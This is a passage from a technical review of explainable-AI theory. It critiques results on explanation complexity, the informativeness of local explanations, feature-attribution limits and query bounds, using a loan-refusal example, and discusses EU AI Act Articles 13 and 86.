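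However, it guarantees very little. With one differing row in the loan table, agreement would still be 99.9%. For a larger model, a surrogate can be far shorter than the model and still have a tiny error. For example, a model with sixty yes/no inputs might follow a short rule except on a million arbitrarily chosen input combinations, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing these exceptions takes about 41 million bits for almost any choice of them. A surrogate that leaves them all out is about 41 million bits shorter than the model and disagrees with it on fewer than one combination in a trillion.

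Rao tries to turn the theorem into a bound on the size of the error. The bound equals the smallest difference between the model's output on some input and any other possible output. For yes/no answers, the bound adds nothing to the fact that the answer is wrong. For a score that can take any value, another score can be arbitrarily close, so the bound is zero. The bound doesn't grow in either case as the gap in complexity widens.

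The actual trade-off depends on the model. For the loan model, it is possible to work out the best decision tree of each size, counting splits instead of bits:

| Splits in the tree | Rows on which the best tree matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 576 (56%) |
| 1 | 704 (69%) |
| 2 | 832 (81%) |
| 3 | 832 (81%) |
| 4 | 960 (94%) |
| 5 | 960 (94%) |
| 6 | 1,024 (100%) |

The third split doesn't reduce the error, but the fourth makes the explanation match the model on 128 more rows, because savings and a guarantor count only when an applicant has both. Rao proves that, beyond some length, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the one before, and takes this as support for stopping at the simplest explanation with an acceptable error. But the theorem is trivially true of any model with finite complexity, because the error reaches zero and stays there once the explanation is as long as the model's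 shortest program. Before that point the gains can come in jumps, as they do here, and someone who stopped at the first split that didn't help would miss the second half of the bank's rule.

Computers can find such curves for real models if the problem is not too large. Vidal and Ferry note that exact methods for training the best possible small tree or rule list could be reused by replacing the true labels with the black-box model's outputs.

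### Random tables

The standard example of an incompressible model is a table in which a fair coin toss decides every answer. Rao claims that for almost every such table with 2ⁿ rows, any explanation shorter than the table by a little more than n bits gets at least a quarter of the rows wrong. For a table of 1,024 rows, an explanation shorter by little more than ten bits would then get at least 256 rows wrong.

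This is false, as a simple explanation shows. The explanation lists the answers for 615 of the 1,024 rows and uses one more bit to give the more common answer among the other 409. It is wrong on at most 204 rows, or about 20%, and takes 616 bits plus a short fixed program. The same method works for tables of any size, so the program's length soon becomes negligible as the table grows.

The proof fails at its last step. For a random table of 1,024 rows, the chance that one particular explanation matches three quarters of the table is at most about 2⁻¹⁸⁵. Rao multiplies this chance by the number of explanations of the permitted length, which is a sound way to bound the chance that any of them succeeds. But there are up to about 2¹⁰¹⁵ of them, so the bound is far greater than 1 and therefore useless. The argument works only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table.

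Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded to study lossy compression, gives the right figure. For a random yes/no table with N rows, an explanation that agrees on a share 1 − D of the rows needs about

N × (1 − H(D)) bits,

where H(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D, and D is at most one half.

The lower limit follows from counting. There are 2ᴺ possible tables, and each explanation can match at most 2^(N·H(D)) of them with errors on no more than DN rows. Covering all the tables therefore takes at least 2^(N(1 − H(D))) different explanations, and telling that many apart takes N(1 − H(D)) bits. Some tables have shorter explanations, but few have much shorter ones. For an explanation that matches three quarters of 1,024 rows, the formula gives 193 bits, and at most one random table in 600 has such an explanation of 183 bits or fewer. Shannon's theory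 also shows that for large tables this length is nearly enough.

| Agreement with a random table of 1,024 rows | Bits needed (rate-distortion) | Bits if one copies some rows and guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 193 | 512 |
| 90% | 544 | 819 |
| 99% | 941 | 1,004 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Copying is wasteful because it stores some rows exactly and records nothing about the others. A better method is to group the rows in threes and store only the more common answer in each group. The stored answer matches all three rows in a quarter of the groups and two of the three in the rest, which comes to 75% agreement on average. This takes one bit for every three rows, or about 342 bits in all. Larger and better-designed groupings get closer to 193 bits.

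Raising agreement from 90% to 99% takes almost 400 bits, about twice as many as raising it from 50%, the level of a coin toss, to 75%. So even for a random table, an explanation can be much shorter than the table if it only has to be right most of the time, but not if it has to be right nearly always.

Rao also uses information theory directly, in a theorem that applies only to explanations shorter, in bits, than the mutual information between a model's inputs and its outputs. A yes/no output holds at most one bit, so no explanation of a model that approves or refuses loans is short enough for the theorem to apply.

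### Why trained models are easier to compress

Almost all possible tables look random, but trained models come from a very small fraction of them. There are 10,080 rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", where A to D are four different inputs out of ten and each may count as a yes or a no. Someone who knows that the bank's rule has this form needs only 14 bits to learn which one it is. For a random table of the same size, even 99% agreement would take 941 bits.

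The contrast is greater for larger networks. A network with sixty yes/no inputs and a million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, takes up 32 million bits plus the code that runs it. This description of its behaviour is about 36 billion times shorter than the full table of its answers. If training is repeatable, the training code, data and random seeds together also describe the network, so K(f) can't be much greater than their combined length.

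Some direct evidence also comes from Craven and Shavlik's small tree, which matched their network on about 86% of the DNA sequences. By comparison, a tree with 15 splits would match a random table with sixty inputs on almost exactly half of the rows.

A trained model is still too long for a person to follow. A page of plain text holds perhaps 24,000 bits, so 32 million bits would fill more than a thousand pages. The network might have a much shorter equivalent, or a one-page surrogate that matches it 95% of the time, but no general theorem determines whether it does, so someone has to search for one.

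Bressan and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied when small decision trees can get close to a yes/no function. The trees ask questions from a fixed set of simple ones, and their depth, the largest number of questions on any path, measures their complexity. For any function and set of questions, exactly one of the following holds:

- Some level of accuracy is out of reach at any depth.
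- Trees can reach any accuracy, but no formula gives a depth that is enough for a given accuracy whatever the distribution of inputs.
- One fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

No function has a guaranteed depth that rises gradually with the accuracy required. The reason resembles boosting, a method for combining weak predictors. Suppose that, however the inputs are weighted, some tree of depth d is right on 60% of the weight. Then some mixture of such trees is right at least 60% of the time on every input, and a vote among enough trees drawn from the mixture is right on all inputs. Asking all these trees' questions in sequence makes a single, deeper tree. When the set of questions is simple enough, the number of trees required doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

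For the loan model the fixed depth is four, since no path needs more than the four relevant questions. The theorem is less reassuring for larger models, because a fixed depth can be very large. The majority vote among 21 inputs has a fixed depth of 21, and its smallest tree has 705,432 leaves.

### More inputs, longer explanations

Many models give a score that changes gradually with the inputs. A function is L-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. Rao shows how to explain any such function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, to within an error of δ. The explanation divides each input's range into m equal parts, which cuts the space into mᵈ cells, and lists the function's value at the centre of each cell. No point is further than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the error is at most L√d/(2m), which is within δ if m is at least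 L√d/(2δ).

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs need 8 parts each, which makes 64 cells. Ten inputs need 16 parts each, which makes about 1.1 trillion cells. For a fixed number of inputs d, the explanation's length grows roughly as (L/δ)ᵈ, apart from a logarithmic factor for writing down each value.

This is an upper limit, since the list always works but something shorter might too. To show that the length is unavoidable, Rao argues in a second theorem that an explanation of k bits must have a worst-case error of at least roughly L × 2^(−k/d). A constant function is a counterexample, because it is L-Lipschitz for every L and a program of a few bits reproduces it exactly. The proof assumes that the function varies across a region by L times the region's width, which is only the most it could vary there. A corollary about linear surrogates has the same problem, because it would give them a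 positive error even on a linear function.

Even if the formula were true, it would not imply exponential growth. Solving it for k gives about d × log₂(L/δ) bits, so doubling the number of inputs only doubles the number of bits. Ten inputs and an error of 0.1 give about 33 bits.

The hardest functions of this kind provably need explanations of at least 1,048,576 bits. Dividing each of the ten ranges into four gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cells. A function can have either a peak of height 0.125 or a dip of the same depth in the middle of each cell, sloping back to zero at the cell's nearest edges, and still be 1-Lipschitz. An explanation that is within 0.1 of the output everywhere must be positive at every peak and negative at every dip, so no two of these functions can share an explanation. There are 2^1,048,576 of them, so at least one needs 1,048,576 bits or more. With two inputs, the same construction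 gives a lower limit of only 16 bits.

In the worst case, the length of an accurate surrogate grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so no explainer can guarantee a short and accurate surrogate for every smooth model with many inputs. A particular model with many inputs can still have a short explanation. For example, a scoring model that adds up 1,000 inputs with equal weights can be described in one line.

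Real inputs also fill little of the available space. Rao shows that if they lie on a set of lower dimension, that dimension replaces d in the exponent, so for data with 1,000 features that lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent would be 10. That is far smaller than 1,000, but ten dimensions already produced a trillion cells in the example above. If short explanations are possible, it must be mostly because of structure in the model itself.

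### Covering fewer inputs

An explanation can also become shorter by applying to fewer cases. Three explanations of Maria's refusal show the trade-off that Poyiadzi and colleagues described between coverage, fidelity and complexity:

| Explanation | Maria's row and the 10 nearest | The 56 rows within two changes | All 1,024 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse" | 82% | 70% | 56% |
| "Approve if income is high or there is a guarantor" | 100% | 96% | 69% |
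| "Approve if income is high and the record is clean, or if there are savings and a guarantor" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Quoting the second explanation's fidelity as 100% without giving the region would be true and quite misleading.

Rao proves, correctly, that the best local explanation of a given length has a worst-case error no greater than that of the best global one, since the global explanation can also be used locally. In a further theorem, Rao makes the much stronger claim that, within a distance r of a case, an explanation of a smooth model needs only about log(Lr/δ) bits. The proof divides the neighbourhood into roughly (Lr/δ)ᵈ small regions and uses a program that finds which region an input falls in and returns the right value for it. The bit count includes L, r and δ but omits the stored values, which make up most of the explanation.

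The landscapes of peaks and dips confirm that the claim is wrong. The theorem allows the neighbourhood to cover the whole space, in which case a few dozen bits would have to be enough for a function that requires over a million bits.

The number of regions, (Lr/δ)ᵈ, remains, and it is still a good argument for local explanations because it falls quickly as the radius r shrinks. With ten inputs, halving r divides it by 1,024. When r is at most δ/L, a single number is enough. But that explanation amounts to telling an applicant that anyone very similar gets about the same score, which is accurate and nearly useless. LIME's coefficients are more useful than this only if the region is large enough for the output to change.

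Coverage can also leave out inputs that never arrive. Suppose the bank takes applications only online, so half of the loan table, 512 rows, never comes up. If the model's answers on those rows were random, K(f) would be around 500 bits or more, yet the short rule would match the model for every applicant. This contradicts Rao's lemma that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. The lemma holds for the worst-case error. For the average, the proof assumes that a simpler model plus corrections for the unused rows would be a shorter description of f, but the corrections can use as many bits as the simpler model saves.

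Some recent methods use this freedom. Vidal and Ferry report that Yajima and Matsui (2026) require a pruned ensemble to match the original only in a region that contains a chosen share of the data. Akkerman and colleagues (2026) also leave out inputs that the original ensemble predicts with low confidence, which lets them compress the ensemble further. The born-again tree algorithm can likewise be restricted to one box of inputs, or to the parts of the space that contain data. The guarantee then depends on how well the region describes the inputs the model will receive. If the bank starts taking applications in its branches, the unused half of the table comes into use, and the short rule may fail anywhere in that half.

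Another option is to show how many cases the explanation leaves out. Pan and colleagues (2020) fit a list of readable rules that approximates the black-box model on some inputs and leaves the rest to the black box. Users can see what share of cases the rules cover and choose between a short list that covers few cases and a longer or less accurate one that covers many. Cases outside the rules get no explanation, which is probably better than a wrong one.

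### What the limits mean for regulation

Rao concludes from the theorems that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error all at once. On this view, regulators have to limit model complexity, tolerate errors in explanations, or give up on explanations that people can understand.

The proof needs the error to grow as models become more complex, but the bound it cites doesn't grow. If "negligible" means that the explanation must be right on every input, the claim follows from the gap theorem for any model too complex for people to understand. If a small share of errors is acceptable, the model with a million exceptions is a counterexample to the reasoning, because adding more arbitrary exceptions could make it as complex as anyone likes before the share of errors became noticeable.

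Rate-distortion theory supports the weaker claim that short, accurate explanations can't be guaranteed for every possible model. A law that allowed every model would also allow large random tables, and no short explanation matches such a table much better than a coin toss. This doesn't show that any model a bank would want to use is that hard to explain. Capability is also different from complexity, as the short program for perfect chess illustrates.

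A more basic objection is that the theorems cover only explanations that predict the model's output for every input, and users can interpret an output without one. This weakens Rao's suggestion that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may ask for contradictory things by requiring high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output. For example, the bank can tell Maria that a guarantor would have reversed her refusal. That explanation takes one sentence and contains no error, however complicated the model is elsewhere. A separate problem is that it tells her little about the rest of the model.

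Rao's practical recommendations are better than the theorem behind them. A rule on explanations should set both a maximum length and a maximum error, because either limit is easy to meet alone. It should also state the explanation's purpose, because an auditor looking for discrimination needs the explanation to hold over far more inputs than an applicant does. Rao also recommends that regulators check that a requirement is feasible before imposing it.

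The last of these is impossible in general if length means Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. It becomes possible once the regulator names a form, such as a decision tree with at most 15 splits. For small enough problems, exact search can then find the most faithful tree within that limit and prove that no better one exists. For larger problems, a developer can show that the requirement is achievable by producing a faithful enough tree, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

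## What a single local explanation rules out: the theory

Maria would have got the loan with a guarantor. That counterfactual is true of her bank's model, but it is also true of countless models that treat other applicants quite differently. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues ask when an explanation of one output narrows down what the model could be. The answer depends on what the reader already knows about the model.

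### The functions a reader can rule out

In the September 2025 version of the paper, the framework has three steps:

1. Let F be the set of functions that the model might be, given what the reader knows beforehand. It could contain every decision tree of depth three, for example, or every differentiable function.
2. The reader sees the model's output at one point, x₀, and discards every function with a different output there. The functions that remain form the set F_predict.
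3. The reader sees the explanation and discards every function that it doesn't fit. This leaves the set F_explain.

An explanation is non-trivial if step 3 rules out at least one function, and informative if F_explain is also less complex than F_predict. An explanation that a developer made up without looking at the model is trivial. An explanation that only repeats the output is also trivial, even though its fidelity is perfect.

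How much an explanation rules out depends heavily on what the reader already knows. Suppose Maria knows only that the model is a table of 1,024 yes/no answers. The counterfactual about the guarantor halves the number of possible tables, but it fixes only one more row. Now suppose she knows that the bank's rule has the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", which allows 10,080 possible rules. The bank's refusal leaves 5,670 of them, the counterfactual about the guarantor leaves 756, and a second counterfactual about income leaves 56. If all the possibilities are equally likely, the guarantor counterfactual gives her 1 bit of information in the first case and 2.9 bits in the second.

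Counting breaks down for curves, because an infinite set can lose infinitely many functions and still be able to do everything it could before. Günther and colleagues therefore measure a set by its Rademacher complexity, which is its ability to fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random, toss a coin to label each one +1 or −1, and pick the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels. The complexity is the average agreement:

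R_n(F) = E_x E_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are the inputs, the σᵢ are their random labels, E_x and E_σ are averages over the inputs and the labels, and "sup" is the largest value that functions in F can reach or approach. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels scores 1. A single function scores 0, because its agreements and disagreements with random labels cancel out on average. A set containing only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone" scores 0.5 for n = 2, because one of the two functions fits both labels when the labels match, and each gets one right and one wrong when they differ.

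Decision trees of depth three show why "non-trivial" is too weak a requirement. A tree's output is flat except at its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at x₀ is zero rules out only the trees that split exactly there, and the remaining trees fit random labels just as well as before.

### Gradients

Suppose a model has one input and one output, both between 0 and 1, and an explainer reports that f(0.5) = 0.7 with a slope of 0.5. If nothing limits how quickly the slope can change, f(0.6) could still be anything from 0 to 1. A straight line would give f(0.6) = 0.75. For f(0.6) to be 0 instead, the second derivative would have to reach a magnitude of at least 150 somewhere between 0.5 and 0.6.

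If the reader knows that the second derivative never exceeds 4 in size, f(0.6) must lie within ½ × 4 × 0.1² = 0.02 of 0.75. Without the slope, the reader could only place f(0.6) between about 0.53 and 0.83. With a limit of 40, the margin around 0.75 grows to 0.2, and with a limit of 400 it is wider than the range of outputs.

A limit on the slope alone doesn't help. If the slope never exceeds 2 in size but may change abruptly, f(0.6) can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, whatever the slope is at 0.5.

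Günther and colleagues prove the general versions of these statements. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function or any polynomial. To prove this, they take the function that best fits the random labels and alter it in a tiny region around x₀ so that its gradient there matches the reported one. The sampled inputs almost surely lie outside a small enough region, so the function still fits their labels. Gradients become informative if the reader knows limits on their size and on how fast they change, or, for polynomials, limits on the degree and coefficients.

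Gradients are uninformative even for functions that stay within a small margin of a straight line, because a ripple such as 0.001 × sin(1000x) hardly affects the output but can change the slope by as much as 1. An explainer that fits a line over a wider region would probably do better for these functions.

The developer can also supplement the explanation, rather than restrict the model, with a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within some distance of x₀. Günther and colleagues prove that this makes gradients informative for any differentiable function with a known limit on its slope. In the example, a guarantee that the second derivative stays below 4 up to an input of 0.6 would give the same margin of 0.02 there, but it would not cover inputs further away.

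### SHAP scores, counterfactuals and anchors

Shapley values can also be uninformative, though this is less obvious because they depend on the model's outputs far from x₀. The scores at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. When features are continuous, a random sample almost never contains such a point. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore fit the sample's labels with tiny leaves and use the rest of the space to produce the required scores. A sum of deep one-feature trees can do the same, even though Shapley values recover each tree's contribution exactly.

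| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | What makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on the gradient's size and rate of change |
| SHAP scores | Any decision tree | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual: some input with a different answer | Any decision tree or continuous function | A limit on depth, or a limit on slope plus the score at that input |
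| Counterfactual: the nearest such input | None of these | No assumption needed |
| Anchor with a precision below 100% | Any decision tree | A limit on depth |
| Anchor with a precision of 100% | None of these | No assumption needed, as long as the rule covers some cases |

The nearest counterfactual is informative because it guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same answer. A perfect anchor gives a similar guarantee for everyone who meets its conditions. In practice, programs usually search for a nearby input with a different answer without proving that it is the nearest, so the counterfactuals they find lack this guarantee.

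Even the smallest sufficient change to a single feature is uninformative without assumptions about the model. If an applicant on £30,000 learns that £45,000 is the lowest income that would have got the loan, they can infer that £44,000 would not have been enough. But this applies only to people who match the applicant on every other feature, and when those features are continuous, the probability that a random applicant matches exactly is zero.

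This shows how strict the definition is, because an applicant may care about exactly those cases. Günther and colleagues still go too far in concluding that nobody can deduce any tangible information from such explanations unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. Suppose a reader has no idea how the model treats the people covered by a rule, then learns that the rule is an anchor for refusal with a precision of 95%. The reader can now predict the model's answer for a random person in that group with 95% accuracy, and the uncertainty about it falls from 1 bit to 0.29. The Rademacher complexity stays the same because its definition uses whichever function best fits the sample already drawn, and some deep tree always has its 5% of exceptions where that fit requires them.

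The negative results also depend on continuous inputs. In the loan table, by contrast, every row has a nonzero chance of appearing in the sample. If Maria knows nothing about the rule and learns the answers for her ten neighbouring rows, the complexity for n = 1 falls from 1,023/1,024 to 1,013/1,024. Her explanation therefore counts as informative, even though the answers for 99% of the table remain unknown. It would be more useful to measure how informative an explanation is than only whether it is informative, and Günther and colleagues call this the obvious next step.

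They also state that any number of uninformative explanations remain uninformative together. This holds for gradients, because one can alter a function around many points as easily as around one, but it doesn't hold for every explainer. Suppose each of two explanations reveals one binary digit, and the model refuses everyone if the digits are equal but could be anything if they differ. Either digit alone is compatible with every model, but seeing that the two are equal shows that the model refuses everyone.

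### Attributions that do no better than guessing

A user might ask a narrower question than what the model could be, such as whether a higher income would raise the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a statistical test. The user sees only an attribution and must decide which of two descriptions of the model's behavior near the case is true, such as "the output rises with income" or "the output falls with income". The test's quality depends on how often it is right when the first description is true and how often it is right when the second is true. If the user ignores the attribution and guesses, these two rates always add up to 1.

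Their main theorem covers attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a set of comparison inputs (the baseline). It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. For such attributions, the two worst-case rates never add up to more than 1, however the user interprets the scores.

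With a single feature, completeness fixes the score as the output minus the average output. If the earlier model with f(0.5) = 0.7 is a straight line and the baseline inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average output is 0.7 and the score is 0 whether the slope is 0.5 or −0.5. Someone who reads a score of 0 as "this feature makes no difference" would be wrong in both cases.

The proof extends this to any case and any score. It starts with any behaviour near the case, then changes the model's outputs farther away until the average produces the desired score. This requires a baseline that reaches beyond the neighbourhood of the case, and a family of models, such as neural networks, rich enough to include the altered versions. A plain gradient doesn't depend on distant outputs, so it does reveal whether the model responds to small enough changes in a feature.

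The theorem is about the worst case, so an attribution could fail there and still be right for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues try to address this with the curves axⁿ − x, where a comes from a normal distribution. They claim that at x = 1 the attribution score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. This is correct if the baseline inputs average zero, but their stated condition, that the nth powers of these inputs average between ½ and 1, doesn't guarantee the result. With n = 2 and a single baseline input of 0.775, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

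Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing at predicting whether the output would rise and at finding the features it was most sensitive to. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

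As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the features, running the model and observing its output. They give an example with ten features and a model whose output never changes by more than its inputs do. If a 5% change in the features can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect this with a probability of over 90%, with no false alarms.

### Each explainer has its own neighbourhood

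Explainers can also disagree because they approximate different parts of the model. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes eight explainers with one general recipe, in which each fits a linear model near one case. To vary the case, LIME and KernelSHAP switch features off, SmoothGrad adds random noise, and Integrated Gradients shrinks all the features towards zero together.

Each model in the explainer's simple family has a largest error over all inputs, and the paper's "no free lunch" theorem starts from the smallest value that this error can take. For every explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least that big. This is because the explanation belongs to the simple family, so it must have an error of at least that size on some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input will do. In the loan table, the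 local rule that matches the model around Maria is wrong on 320 rows elsewhere. The theorem doesn't show how far away the bad neighbourhood is, so an explanation could still be accurate wherever its reader needs it. The result of Bilodeau and colleagues is more worrying because it concerns the neighbourhood that the user asked about.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* recommends explainers that recover the black box exactly whenever it belongs to the simple family. For linear models with continuous features, gradients and SmoothGrad do this by returning the weights. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a weight of 2 on a feature with the value −3 appears as −6. A reader could wrongly conclude from the minus sign that raising the feature lowers the output. For binary features, the paper instead recommends methods that switch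 features on and off, because they can recover the model and gradients are meaningless there.

The same division appeared in an experiment with a network that predicted life expectancy. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were better at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced those features with zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients were better when the test added noise.

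### Real models are not arbitrary functions

A fair objection to these theorems is that they concern arbitrary differentiable functions, while training produces a narrow range of models. Every real decision tree also has a limited depth, if only because a tree grown on N records has at most N leaves. A reader who knows N could therefore use the positive result for SHAP on trees of limited depth. But for trees of depth K, the proof uses samples of at least 2ᴷ points, which is over a million for a depth of 20, so the result may have little practical value for deep trees.

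For smooth models, whether a gradient is useful as an explanation depends on how low the model's curvature is. Günther and colleagues note that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so useful models can have this property. They don't settle how low the curvature has to be for a gradient to be useful in practice.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions can fail even on extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2025) finds that Shapley values and LIME can't reliably detect which features matter locally, even when the features are independent and the computation is exact.

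The objection therefore refutes the broad claim that explanations of complex models contain no information. The tabular networks that Bilodeau and colleagues trained had enough structure for gradients and LIME to beat guessing on some tasks. The objection is a much weaker defense of using SHAP to decide which way to change a feature, because SHAP did badly on the same networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that, without strong additional knowledge of the model, a user can't know in advance whether an attribution will work.

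### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems significantly affects them. Whoever uses the system must explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) lists assessing loan applications as a high-risk use, so Article 86 would cover the refusal of Maria's application.

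Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that today's local explainers could be appropriate under the Act, unless the developer also states that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. Two of them had already argued against using such explainers to meet legal duties, in Bordt, Finck and colleagues' *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). That paper dealt with situations where the parties' interests conflict, but the newer argument also applies to honest developers, because even a perfectly computed explanation can be uninformative.

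A developer's assurance about the model would also need checking. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries an auditor needs to test whether a model's decisions and explanations are consistent.

The objection to Rao's reading of Article 13 applies here too, because Article 86 is about one decision and the theorems are about reconstructing the model. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that practical explainers probe the model at other inputs too, and that one can hardly judge an explainer formally by looking at each explanation in isolation. This is a good reason to test explainers on many cases, but it doesn't show that the law requires an explanation from which Maria could work out other people's results. If she learns that a guarantor would have been enough, she can look for one without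 knowing those results. The theorems matter more if she wants to contest the refusal by comparing it with decisions about other applicants, because she may learn nothing about those decisions from her explanation.

It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendments adopted in 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that control access to essential services, to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates concern Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and warns against assuming that the whole Act was postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section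 1 of Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that it owes Maria no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

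## How many queries an explanation needs: theory and simulation

A short, informative explanation of a model may exist without any explainer finding it. LIME and KernelSHAP learn about a model only by running it, and every run takes time or costs money. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, ask how many runs such a method needs, whereas Rao asked how short an explanation can be.

### Explanation as a noisy message

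Their answer comes from the theory of communication. The set of features that matter is a message, and the explainer tries to read it. Each run of the model is one use of a channel. The explainer sends in a mask, the string of ones and zeros that switches features on and off, and gets back an output that depends on the message but also contains noise. In the simplest version, the output is

Y = z₁φ₁ + … + z_dφ_d + ε,

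where z is the mask, d is the number of features, φᵢ is the score of feature i, and ε is a random error with standard deviation σ.

The explanation rate is the number of bits in the message divided by the number of queries, R = H(S)/T, where S is the set of relevant features and T is the number of queries. The capacity C is the most information that one output can carry about the scores, on average, under the best way of choosing masks. The paper has two main theorems:

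- **Converse:** if R is greater than C, the probability of naming the wrong set approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, whatever method the explainer uses.
- **Achievability:** if R is less than C, an explainer that tries every possible set and keeps the best fit has a probability of error that approaches 0.

The converse rests on the fact that T queries can't carry more than T × C bits. Its proof drops a non-negative term from the wrong side of an inequality. This mistake doesn't matter for LIME or KernelSHAP, because the term is zero for any explainer that chooses its masks at random or from the outputs it has already seen.

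Most black-box models give the same output every time they receive the same input, so the noise term ε mainly stands for whatever a weighted sum can't reproduce. Karakaya and Ercetin treat this misfit as random noise and describe that as the worst case. This assumption is safe for showing that an explanation is possible, but less safe for showing that one is impossible, because a better explainer might exploit regularities in the misfit.

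The basic argument also works without noise. Each query to the loan model yields at most 1 bit of information, so an explainer needs at least 14 queries to be sure of finding the bank's rule among the 10,080 rules of the same form.

### A few relevant features or many scores

If k of the d features matter and every set of k is equally likely, the message has log₂ C(d, k) bits, where C(d, k) is the number of such sets. This is roughly k log₂(d/k) when k is much smaller than d, so the converse requires

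T > (k/C) log₂(d/k).

A dense explanation gives a score for every feature. If the scores lie between −B and B and the reader wants them to a precision of δ, the message has about d log₂(B/δ) bits, and the requirement becomes

T > (d/C) log₂(B/δ).

Naming 5 relevant features out of 100 takes 26 bits, while giving all 100 scores with B/δ = 100 takes about 660. With 200 features, naming 5 takes only 31 bits, but giving all the scores takes twice as many bits as it did with 100.

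Karakaya and Ercetin conclude that the number of queries a dense explanation needs grows at least linearly with the number of features. Their bound grows slightly more slowly than that, because an output that sums more scores varies more and can carry more bits. They also use the contrast between dense and sparse explanations to explain why LIME, which keeps only a few features, succeeds where KernelSHAP fails. But a lower bound on queries can't show that LIME succeeds, and the contrast applies only to models in which few features matter.

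### Two relevant features out of twelve

The main simulation is small enough to check by hand. Two of 12 features matter, their scores come from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 66 possible pairs of features, so the message has log₂ 66 ≈ 6.04 bits.

The most informative single mask switches everything on. The output is then the sum of the two relevant scores plus noise, and it carries

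½ log₂(1 + 2/0.1²) = 3.83 bits.

Since 6.04/3.83 = 1.58, the bound requires at least two queries. But two are far too few, because with two outputs and two unknown scores, any two features fit the outputs exactly if each is on in at least one query and their on/off patterns differ. As many as 48 of the 66 pairs can meet these conditions, and the best-fit rule can't distinguish between them.

Smarter guessing doesn't help much. Two queries give each feature one of four patterns: on twice, on then off, off then on, or off twice. The outputs depend on the relevant pair only through its two patterns, and there are at most ten combinations of patterns. Within each combination the explainer can only guess, so it names the right pair at most 10 times in 66. The same argument works for other numbers of queries:

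| Queries | Most bits the capacity allows | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 5% |
| 2 | 7.7 | 15% |
| 3 | 11.5 | 48% |
| 4 | 15.3 | No limit from this argument |

The capacity is misleading here because it includes information about the size of the scores, while the all-on mask reveals nothing about which features those scores belong to. Lower noise makes the problem worse. At σ = 0.01, the same formula gives 7.14 bits, so the bound would allow a single query to identify the pair.

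This affects the achievability theorem. If the number of features is fixed, the rate falls towards zero as queries accumulate, so it eventually meets the theorem's condition for any capacity above zero. The theorem then implies only that enough queries will find the right features, which is true. For the rate to stay constant, the number of features must grow with the number of queries, and then the theorem is false as stated. Each query can reveal at most whether each of the two relevant features is on, which is 2 bits about their identity. At a rate of 3 bits per query, below the supposed capacity of 3.83, there are far more features than possible on/off patterns across the queries, so most features can't be told apart from others.

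The proof shows that each wrong set becomes distinguishable from the right one as queries accumulate, but its further claim that the total error vanishes exactly when R is below C has no derivation. The capacity bound is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Allowing k bits per query for k relevant features gives a better bound in this example. Since 6.04/2 = 3.02, the explainer needs at least four queries, though four may not be enough either.

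### Exhaustive search, Lasso and least squares

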